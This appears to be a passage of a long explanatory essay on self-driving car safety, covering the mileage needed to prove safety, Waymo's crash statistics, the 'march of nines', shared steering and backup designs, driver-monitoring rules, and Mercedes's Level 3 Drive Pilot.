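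A company with many cars can collect trips much faster than one owner can, but deaths are so rare that even a large test fleet would need years to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

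The 275 million miles are a minimum, enough only if no one dies during testing. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Crashes and injuries are common enough that researchers can learn something about their rates from a few million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe before release by test-driving alone, and would need other methods too.

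By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in that calculation. But its record includes at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him. The human death rate also includes people who died through no fault of the driver, so a fair comparison must include this death. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful test of deaths alone.

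### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to measure its rate of less severe crashes. The company publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with police records from the same areas. It counts every crash involving one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Miles per Waymo crash |
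|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.5 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 3.4 million |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | about 20 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 90 million |

Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95 percent figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

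The human benchmark varies from place to place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A self-driving car that drives equally well in both cities could therefore be safer than people in San Francisco and more dangerous than people in Phoenix. Waymo reweights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury count to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the comparison, and Waymo has an interest in the result.

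For that reason, the IIHS study is the most valuable check. It found 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts that at one crash every 780,000 miles, compared with one every 246,000 for human drivers in the same places.

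The IIHS results varied more across cities than Waymo's. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in Phoenix (76 percent), Los Angeles (71 percent) and San Francisco (35 percent), but 4 percent more often in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two measures cover different crashes, and Waymo's includes an adjustment for unreported injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's low San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. Nobody has fully explained the gap, so the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco remains uncertain.

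Robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using federal reports on driverless cars from several companies. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the 28 percent rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. The sample had only 80 crashes with people aboard, and cars carrying passengers may use different routes from empty ones. Still, some of Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes probably comes from empty seats. Empty seats can't explain all of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 percent.

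In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer human-driven cars therefore close very little of the gap, which answers much of the objection from some critics that Waymo's new, well-equipped cars are being compared with old ones that lack automatic emergency braking. Infobae reports a different complaint from Phil Koopman, that a dashboard of totals can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams, minor incidents and strange failures. His warning about what the totals leave out is fair, but it doesn't make the injury figures wrong.

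There is strong evidence that a passenger can look away on ordinary streets in these cities, but it doesn't extend to our commuter, who drives mostly on a highway. The IIHS study covered a period when Waymo carried no passengers on freeways, where human drivers have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles to report them separately. Waymo also doesn't operate in any city with much snow.

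### The march of nines

Waymo took a long time to get this far. Karpathy told Patel that the car drove perfectly when a friend at the company gave him a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Karpathy thought then that self-driving was very close. By the rule behind the 1-in-333 figure, one ride without a failure rules out only cars that fail on more than 95 percent of rides.

Karpathy now calls the work after such a demonstration a "march of nines". A car that succeeds 90 percent of the time has reached the first nine, and engineers must then reach 99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. He estimated that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, and that more remained.

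He gave no unit, so it isn't clear how many nines are enough. The human baseline is 99.998 percent per ten-mile trip but 99.9998 percent per mile, which adds a nine without any change in the driving. In any unit, each added nine means one-tenth as many failures. To go from failing on one trip in ten to one in 50,000, a car has to cut its failure rate by a factor of 5,000, which takes about 3.7 more nines. At Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, that would take about six to nine years.

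Waymo's figures are a rough test of whether self-driving systems gain nines of reliability at a steady pace. Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 7.1 million miles, as Jang notes in a summary of earlier studies. Another nine, meaning a tenfold improvement, would have raised that to 98 percent. Over all 271.3 million miles, the reduction is 82 percent. Averaging in the early miles can't account for the lack of a recent jump, because Waymo also reported 82 percent for the roughly 170 million miles it had driven by December 2025. If its cars had been ten times better over the next 100 million miles, the overall reduction would have reached about 88 percent by June.

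But this test is seriously flawed because its figures include crashes that other people caused. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Jang found that in fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front, whereas human drivers are equally likely to be in either position. Better software can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi, so the cars' own errors could have become much rarer without visibly changing the total. At intersections, where the car has more opportunity to avoid a crash, Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404.

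One good reason to expect later nines to take more work is that engineers have to find failures before they can fix them, and each nine makes the remaining failures ten times harder to find. To observe ten failures, a test fleet has to drive about 100,000 miles if the car fails every 10,000 miles, and about 10 million miles if it fails every million. But miles have become much easier to collect. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in two or three days.

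Karpathy's rule that each nine takes about the same amount of work could therefore hold for a company whose fleet grows about tenfold with each nine, but not for one whose fleet stays the same size. He offered it as an impression from experience, and was unsure even whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. The rule is useful mainly as a warning against reading too much into a good demonstration. If it does hold, a carmaker that sells supervised cars needs another two years or so for each nine, and the owner gets almost none of her free time until the last one.

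### Nearly perfect, or slightly better than people

How reliable a self-driving system must be depends on the standard, and people disagree about which standard to use. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting for perfection. Their model projected American road deaths over several decades in 500 scenarios. In every scenario, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run than waiting.

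| | Introduced when slightly better | Introduced when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than people | About 90% better |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars save more lives because they have twenty more years to replace human drivers and because, under the model's assumptions, they improve as they drive and are nearly perfect by 2035. If regulators could get nearly perfect cars by waiting two years instead of twenty, much of the difference would disappear. The result also depends on the public tolerating the crashes. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could halt the industry, and thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro,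 a self-driving company, and said this had no influence on the work.

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state highway safety officials, similarly says in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. Streetsblog USA's headline on the same research calls the human safety bar "way too low".

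For a regulator who wants fewer deaths, Kalra and Groves have the better argument, provided the cars are safer with nobody watching. Their model doesn't apply to a car that is 10 percent safer only while its owner supervises it. The choice is also different for one person deciding whether to look away. The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk or texting, so a car 10 percent safer than average may well be more dangerous than a sober, careful owner. If she lets it drive, her own risk could rise even as total deaths across the country fall.

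In some of its tests, Waymo compares its system with a stricter benchmark, a simulated driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. That seems closer to what a careful owner should want before she stops watching. But no one has a real-world crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

A small advantage is also hard to demonstrate. Suppose people crash once per 500,000 miles and a car's true crash rate is 10 percent lower. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 120 million miles of driving to show with 95 percent confidence that the car crashes less often than people do. The same test for deaths would take about 22 billion miles. If the car crashed only a third as often as people, a few million miles would usually be enough to show that it crashes less. A regulator who accepts "slightly better than people"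 would therefore have to allow the cars on the road before anyone could be sure they were better at all. Requiring a wide margin may delay some benefits, but a company can show that its cars meet the requirement.

### Tesla's cars and the meaning of an intervention

No comparable record exists for Tesla. IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders can only estimate other companies' crash rates. The estimate for Tesla's Austin robotaxis is one crash every 57,000 miles. That looks worse than Waymo's rate, which is roughly one every 125,000 miles if all 797 of its reported crashes happened in the first half of 2026. But the two figures may not count the same kinds of crash. The Tesla estimate also doesn't show how safe the software is by itself, unless it separates cars with a supervisor on board from cars without one.

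People often judge the progress of the supervised cars that Tesla sells to ordinary owners by how far a car goes between interventions. But the share of interventions that prevent a crash can vary enormously. The owners in MIT's study went about 6 miles between disengagements. If every disengagement had prevented a crash, Autopilot would have been unusable. For the car by itself to have matched the human crash rate, only about one disengagement in 83,000 could have prevented a crash. The true share was presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the number of disengagements alone.

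The same difficulty affects much better systems. Suppose a newer car goes 1,000 miles between interventions. If one in a hundred interventions prevents a crash, the car has a hazardous failure every 100,000 miles and is five times worse than human drivers. If one in a thousand does, it has a hazardous failure every million miles and is twice as good. Owners usually can't tell the two cases apart, because they rarely find out what would have happened if they hadn't intervened.

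An owner may also intervene less often because she has learned to avoid the roads her car handles badly, or because she has grown complacent. Even if neither is true, an owner who has gone 5,000 miles without intervening can be 95 percent confident only that her car requires intervention less than once every 1,700 miles or so. She would have to go 1.5 million miles without intervening to show from that record alone that the car could match the human baseline without her.

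## Three designs that avoid unreliable supervision

An owner can't show that her car is safe without supervision. Until the carmaker can, it must decide what she should do at the wheel. It can have her supervise the car and hope that she pays attention. Alternatively, it can keep her steering, check that she is watching, or build a car that needs no supervision on certain roads.

### Steering together

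A driver and a car can steer at the same time, so automation doesn't have to replace steering with watching, as the second step of the argument assumes. A person and a computer *share* control if they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* it if they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces this distinction to work that Sheridan published with a colleague in 1978. Tesla's Autopilot trades control, since either the car steers or the driver does.

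In *haptic shared control*, a motor applies a turning force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. She can feel which way the software is steering, and either let the wheel turn or push against it. If the car starts to drift towards a barrier, she pushes harder, much as she would in a side wind, and doesn't have to reach for the wheel or switch anything off first.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements on 24 drivers at Delft University of Technology. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and travelled along a simulated rural road at a fixed 31 miles per hour. They could steer but not use the pedals. Each drive took less than two minutes and required them to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. On half of the automated drives,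 the driver and the car steered together. On the other half, the car steered alone until the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force. She then had full control until about a second after she stopped turning it. Every automated drive included one silent failure, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist.

Drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner when they shared the steering with the car than when they traded it, a large difference. They also kept a larger time margin before a collision with the motorcyclist, but by only 0.35 standard deviations. This margin is better evidence than the reaction times, because the researchers timed reactions differently in the two modes. With shared steering, they stopped the clock when the driver and the car began to push against each other, whereas with traded steering they stopped it when the driver gained authority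 over the wheel.

The experiment doesn't show whether shared steering prevents complacency. The researchers told the drivers that the car might cause collisions, and it did something that could cause one every couple of minutes, so the drivers had no time to learn to trust it. George and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also left warnings and takeover requests out of the traded mode, though a carmaker would probably include them.

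Some drivers said that shared steering made them feel more in control, but others disliked feeling the wheel push against them. One felt forced into certain moves, and therefore less responsible for them. Feeling in control may be a poor guide to safety, since drivers tended to report more control on the drives in which they reacted later.

De Winter, Abbink and their coauthor disagree in the 2022 article about whether sharing control is worth the trouble. De Winter had argued in an earlier paper that it performs only slightly better than ordinary driving. Abbink replies that it is meant to keep people involved enough to catch the automation's errors, not to improve their performance. They agree, however, that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading it works better in simple ones. Quiet divided highways are among the simplest places to drive, so shared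 steering may be least useful on the roads where drivers most want help.

It also gives the driver little of what she hoped to gain. Because her hands stay on the wheel, she gets only partial relief from steering and no free time, however good the software becomes. In return, she spends less time watching with nothing to do.

A mild form of sharing is already common. *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (IIHS, 2024) recommends that lane centring stay on when the driver adjusts the wheel within her lane, because a system that switches off each time discourages her from steering at all. Of the 14 systems IIHS tested, only General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's two systems switched off.

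### Automation as a backup

A carmaker can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the computer monitors. Nobody has to supervise the automation, because it acts only when the driver has made a mistake or stopped paying attention. Automatic emergency braking is the simplest example, and its record of halving rear-end crashes is the best evidence for the approach.

*Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control With Context-Based and Invisible Interfaces* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) tested a more ambitious backup on 91 students. Each student spent under three minutes in a desktop simulator while doing a memory task on a laptop to one side. Some supervised a self-driving car, some drove by hand, and the rest drove while a camera tracked their eyes. For half of this last group, the car took over the steering and slowed down whenever they looked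 away for too long. For the other half, it did so only if it was also about to leave the road or hit something.

The researchers had programmed the automation to drive into two obstacles on the way. The first, a fallen tree, appeared about five seconds ahead at the car's normal speed, and the second, a stalled motorcycle, appeared about two seconds ahead.

People who supervised looked away from the road 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those with a backup and 53 percent for those driving by hand. Supervisors also failed to respond to an obstacle in 16 of 52 encounters (31 percent), while drivers with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid one in 3 of 102.

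These figures make the backup look much safer than it was. Drivers with a backup hit the obstacle in 45 of the 102 encounters, while people driving by hand hit none in 24. Cabrall and colleagues blame 37 of the collisions on the equipment. In 18 the software malfunctioned, and in 19 the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the car. Because of a programming mistake, drivers had to look at the road for four seconds instead of two before the car returned control. A driver who looked up when the motorcycle appeared two seconds ahead could not get control back in time to avoid it.

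Better software would presumably prevent many of these collisions, but the 19 drivers who could not regain control show that the design itself is risky. A backup that can overrule a distracted driver can also overrule one who has just seen the danger. The comparison of 31 percent with 3 percent is also weak, because the researchers judged the supervisors by recorded steering and braking but the others by an experimenter's impression.

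Drivers preferred a backup that stepped in less often. One version reacted to every long glance and was active 56 percent of the time. Another reacted only if there was also a conflict on the road and was active 17 percent of the time. Drivers who could see the backup's status rated the first version 3.9 out of 10 and the second 6.3. But drivers hit the motorcycle in 33 of 50 encounters with the second version, compared with 12 of 52 with the first. The first version slowed the car so much that some drivers may never have reached the motorcycle, so these results don't show which version was safer.

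The researchers hid the backup's status from half of the drivers who had one, hoping that people would not rely on something they didn't know about. This made no clear difference in such short drives. Hiding the backup from owners would be hard, because they would have read about it before buying the car and would soon notice it working.

A backup can make our commuter safer, but it doesn't make her trip easier, because she still does all the driving. Under the earlier scoring for a one-hour trip, she stays at zero.

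### Making the driver watch

Most researchers have tried to improve supervision rather than get rid of it. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) surveyed influential studies of people and automation and found that fewer than about 5 percent recommended avoiding supervision altogether. Carmakers have mostly taken the same approach, accepting that drivers will watch instead of steer and trying to stop them from watching badly.

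A camera follows the driver's eyes or head, and sensors in the wheel detect her hands. If she looks away or lets go for too long, the car warns her, first gently and then more insistently. If she still doesn't respond, it slows down and stops. IIHS sets these time limits in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

| Time since the driver disengaged | What the car should have started | Distance covered at 60 mph |
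|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message | 880 feet |
| 20 seconds | A third kind of alert, or an emergency slowdown | A third of a mile |
| 35 seconds | An emergency slowdown, whatever the alerts | More than half a mile |

The car should then call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. IIHS also expects it to check that the driver is wearing a seat belt and that emergency braking is on.

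To test the monitoring, engineers covered the camera, draped cheesecloth over the driver's face, and had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. None of the 14 systems passed every monitoring test. In the first ratings, published in March 2024, no system was rated good. Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, one GMC system and one Nissan system were marginal, and the other eleven were poor. Teammate began its alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Another Lexus system took no emergency action if the driver ignored its warnings.

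Every category had at least one system that did well, so carmakers already know how to meet each requirement. Some have since changed their software, and Tesla's two poor ratings were for versions from before its December 2023 recall. But carmakers can still win IIHS's main award without good safeguards. The criteria in *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash protection, headlights and emergency braking, but not how a system monitors the driver supervising it.

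UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, makes some safeguards compulsory in the European Union and other places that apply it. It covers "driver control assistance systems", which in practice means supervised automation. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if she isn't, and stop if she remains unresponsive. If she is disengaged for long enough or often enough, she can't use the system again until she restarts the car. The regulation also prohibits carmakers from misleading customers about what the system can do. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and IIHS ratings are voluntary, so an American carmaker can sell a system rated poor.

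Koopman thinks a monitoring system should help the driver stay attentive as well as detect when she isn't. If she stops paying attention, the car should immediately drive more cautiously and, if she still doesn't respond, stop somewhere safe. After a crash, investigators should ask whether the car detected her inattention and whether it tried to reduce the risk. If it did neither, the carmaker has no good excuse for blaming her.

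Koopman also wants the car to enforce its own operating domain. A manual might tell drivers not to use a system in fog or where lane markings are worn, but they can't know how thick the fog or how faint the paint has to be before the cameras stop working. If a limit is a matter of degree, the car should detect it, warn the driver and switch off in an orderly way. The driver can manage a clear-cut limit, such as the system never responding to traffic lights. Koopman considers it a design defect if the car swerves too suddenly for an ordinary driver to correct, and he doesn't think better supervision is a reasonable answer.

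This list is sensible, but engineers can't yet build everything on it. For example, Koopman wants cars to refuse to run their automation for a drunk driver. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that NHTSA told Congress in February it knew of no technology in cars that could passively measure a driver's alcohol level. American law calls for new cars to detect impaired drivers by 2027.

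### Whether alerts work, and what they cost

Alerts change what drivers do. In Volvo's test-track experiments, drivers who got reminders looked at the road much more, but 28 percent still hit the obstacle. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot let warnings escalate about two-thirds less often after their first week, but they triggered more first-stage warnings. They seem to have learned how quickly they had to respond, and to have used the time between warnings for other things. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would have thought its drivers were becoming more attentive.

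The evidence on keeping hands on the wheel is mixed. In the Delft backup experiment, supervising drivers who had to keep a hand on the wheel failed to respond in 4 of 26 encounters, compared with 12 of 26 for those with their hands off. The whole difference came from the first obstacle, a fallen tree. When the motorcycle appeared a minute later, two people in each group failed to respond. The researchers acknowledge that some hands-off drivers may at first have been unsure whether they were allowed to intervene. Volvo's drivers had half an hour to come to trust their car, and holding the wheel did not help them.

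Monitoring therefore works best against long lapses, such as sleeping or texting. It can't do much about a driver who sees the obstacle and expects the car to avoid it. A car could also meet every IIHS time limit and still hit something before its first alert, because many emergencies last less than ten seconds.

Stricter monitoring makes supervision less pleasant, mostly for drivers who weren't really supervising. In the one-hour trip scored earlier, a driver who spent half the time on her phone gained about 8, while one who watched the road gained 0.99. A camera that made the first driver watch the road would remove most of that gain. Enforcement therefore strengthens the weak claim by removing the free time that drivers have been taking before release.

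The only drawback for the careful driver is false alarms. If each one is half as bad for her as a surprise intervention, two false alarms in an hour would cancel her whole gain. This could easily happen with crude sensors. In the IIHS study of Autopilot, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the warnings, but hadn't moved the wheel enough for the car to detect it. A camera that tracks her eyes accurately should bother her less, and the owners IIHS surveyed mostly didn't mind reminders.

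### Why Google gave up on supervised driving

Google considered selling a car that drivers would supervise on highways, but changed its mind after watching people use one. The company described this in a monthly report on its self-driving project in October 2015.

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent its Lexus test cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. The employees drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then switched on the automation. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention the whole time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew cameras were recording them.

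Google's volunteers said the car made their commutes less stressful and tiring. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner when she got home. But Google also saw one volunteer turn around while the car was going 65 miles per hour and search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. The company concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that would need no help from them.

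Google tested the product on people much like its first customers, and they misused it even though they knew they were on camera. The account is Google's own, written three years later, when the company was promoting the alternative. The report doesn't give the number of volunteers or how often they looked away, and the trial didn't show that modern eye-tracking and alerts would have failed. But the volunteers felt relieved and also paid less attention, as many owners of supervised cars seem to today.

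Google's choice assumes that the first three steps of the argument are correct. A company can still release a car sooner by limiting it to a few roads in a few cities at first. Waymo's safety record suggests that this can work, but it took many years and a lot of money.

### Looking away under Level 3 rules

Conditional automation (Level 3) was supposed to give private owners some of the same freedom. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets rules for cars that keep to their lane without the driver watching. It allows this only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited the cars to 60 km/h (37 mph). Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed lane changes.

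Under the regulation, the handover works like this:

1. The car detects that it is approaching the edge of its operating domain, or that something has gone wrong.
2. It asks the driver to take over, with warnings that become more insistent.
3. If she takes control, the automation switches off.
4. If she doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds from its first request, then slows down and stops with its hazard lights on.

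The car must deal with an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. It also has to avoid any foreseeable crash that a competent and careful human driver could prevent, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver's crash rate. The driver has to stay belted in her seat. She can read but can't sleep, because the car checks for signs that she is available, such as blinking or moving her head.

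A slow car is much easier to stop safely, which helps explain why the first Level 3 systems were for traffic jams. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared, about the rate expected under the regulation for such a stop, needs roughly 130 feet to stop from 40 miles per hour. From the top speed the regulation allows, it needs more than 500 feet, and the traffic behind is moving much faster.

### The short life of Drive Pilot

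Mercedes-Benz sold the best-known Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. In Germany it first worked at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h (59 mph), according to *The 2026 Mercedes S-Class Comes With Major Autonomous Driving Update* (Gallardo, 2025). According to WardsAuto, it was also the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States, but it was available only in California and Nevada, on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and worked at up to 40 mph.

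In January 2026, electrive reported that Mercedes had put Level 3 on hold (*Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance*). Consumer Reports says Drive Pilot isn't currently offered on the S-Class. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulations, which vary by state, and the system's value to customers.

Customers may well have found Drive Pilot expensive. The subscription cost $2,500 a year, according to InsideEVs, on top of the hardware. Suppose our commuter spent ten minutes of each trip in highway traffic slow enough for Drive Pilot. Over 240 workdays, she could look away for 80 hours, at about $31 an hour. Tesla's supervised software costs her about $3.70 an hour and works for most of the trip. Being able to look away is more valuable, but Drive Pilot allowed it for so little of her time that Tesla's cheaper system could easily look like the better buy.

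Mercedes's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, also works on city streets, but the driver has to keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road. Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", which isn't a level on SAE's scale. The company is also working towards driverless cars. Nvidia's Soares describes a version of the S-Class that will support robotaxi services in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. Mercedes has therefore moved away from Level 3 in both directions, and its customers get a car that does more of the driving but that they have to watch again.

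The table lists other companies that have made or announced Level 3 cars. The entries for BMW and General Motors come from the companies' announcements, and those for China come from its industry ministry.

| System | Where | Top speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Germany | 95 km/h (59 mph) | Paused in January 2026 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | California and Nevada | 40 mph | Dropped in favour of a Level 2 system |
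| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | 60 km/h (37 mph) | On sale from March 2024 |
| Changan Deepal sedan | Set roads in Chongqing | 50 km/h (31 mph) | Approved for trials in December 2025 |
| BAIC Arcfox sedan | Set roads in Beijing | 80 km/h (50 mph) | Approved for trials in December 2025 |
| General Motors "eyes-off" driving | US highways | Not announced | Promised for 2028, first on the Cadillac Escalade IQ |

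The Chinese approvals let designated companies, not ordinary buyers, operate Level 3 cars. Mercedes's withdrawal suggests that a very small operating domain is hard to sell, even if the car works well inside it. The withdrawal doesn't prove that Level 3 is unsafe, since Mercedes's stated reasons were about regulation and customers.

### Release one road at a time

Limited domains allow the benefits of self-driving to arrive gradually. Suppose a car can drive itself unwatched for 42 minutes of our commuter's one-hour trip, and she drives the other 18 minutes by hand. A full hour after release was worth 13 in the earlier example, so this trip is worth about 9.1. That is about nine times the 0.99 she got from a nearly perfect car that she had to supervise for the whole hour.

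On any one road, however, the weak claim still holds. If the car isn't reliable enough on the highway, she has to watch it there and gets no free time. A smaller domain makes the engineers' job easier because the car meets fewer kinds of situation, but it doesn't lower the standard. The standard is higher on highways, because people crash less there. Judging by interstates' share of American mileage and crashes, people have roughly one police-reported crash every 1.3 million miles on them. A car with a hazardous failure every 500,000 highway miles would match the average driver on all roads, but would be well over twice as dangerous as people driving on the same highway.

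The free time also has to come in stretches long enough to use. Our commuter could answer email or watch a film during 42 uninterrupted minutes. If a traffic-jam system freed her for three minutes at a time, she would spend much of that time finding her place and preparing to take over again. Because Mercedes limited the speeds and places at which Drive Pilot could be used, the system was probably worth less than you would expect from its total hours.

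With Level 3, she also has to take over at the edge of the domain. This is less worrying if the edge is an exit on the car's map, because the car can warn her well ahead. She would also take over twice a day, which gives her the practice that the supervisor of a very reliable car never gets. In the Chalmers experiment, drivers who had been free to look away all avoided the obstacle after an early warning.

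Unplanned takeovers are harder because fog or new roadworks can create conditions the car isn't designed to handle, with little notice. The car then has to detect that it has reached its limit and stop safely if she is slow to respond. If it fails to detect this, she is in more danger than a supervising driver, since nobody has asked her to look at the road.

A driverless car has to stop or find a way round a problem without its passenger's help, so she never has to take over. A robotaxi service can refuse trips that leave its area. A private car with the same ability would be less restrictive, because its owner could drive the remaining roads herself, but she would still need a licence and enough practice to drive them well.
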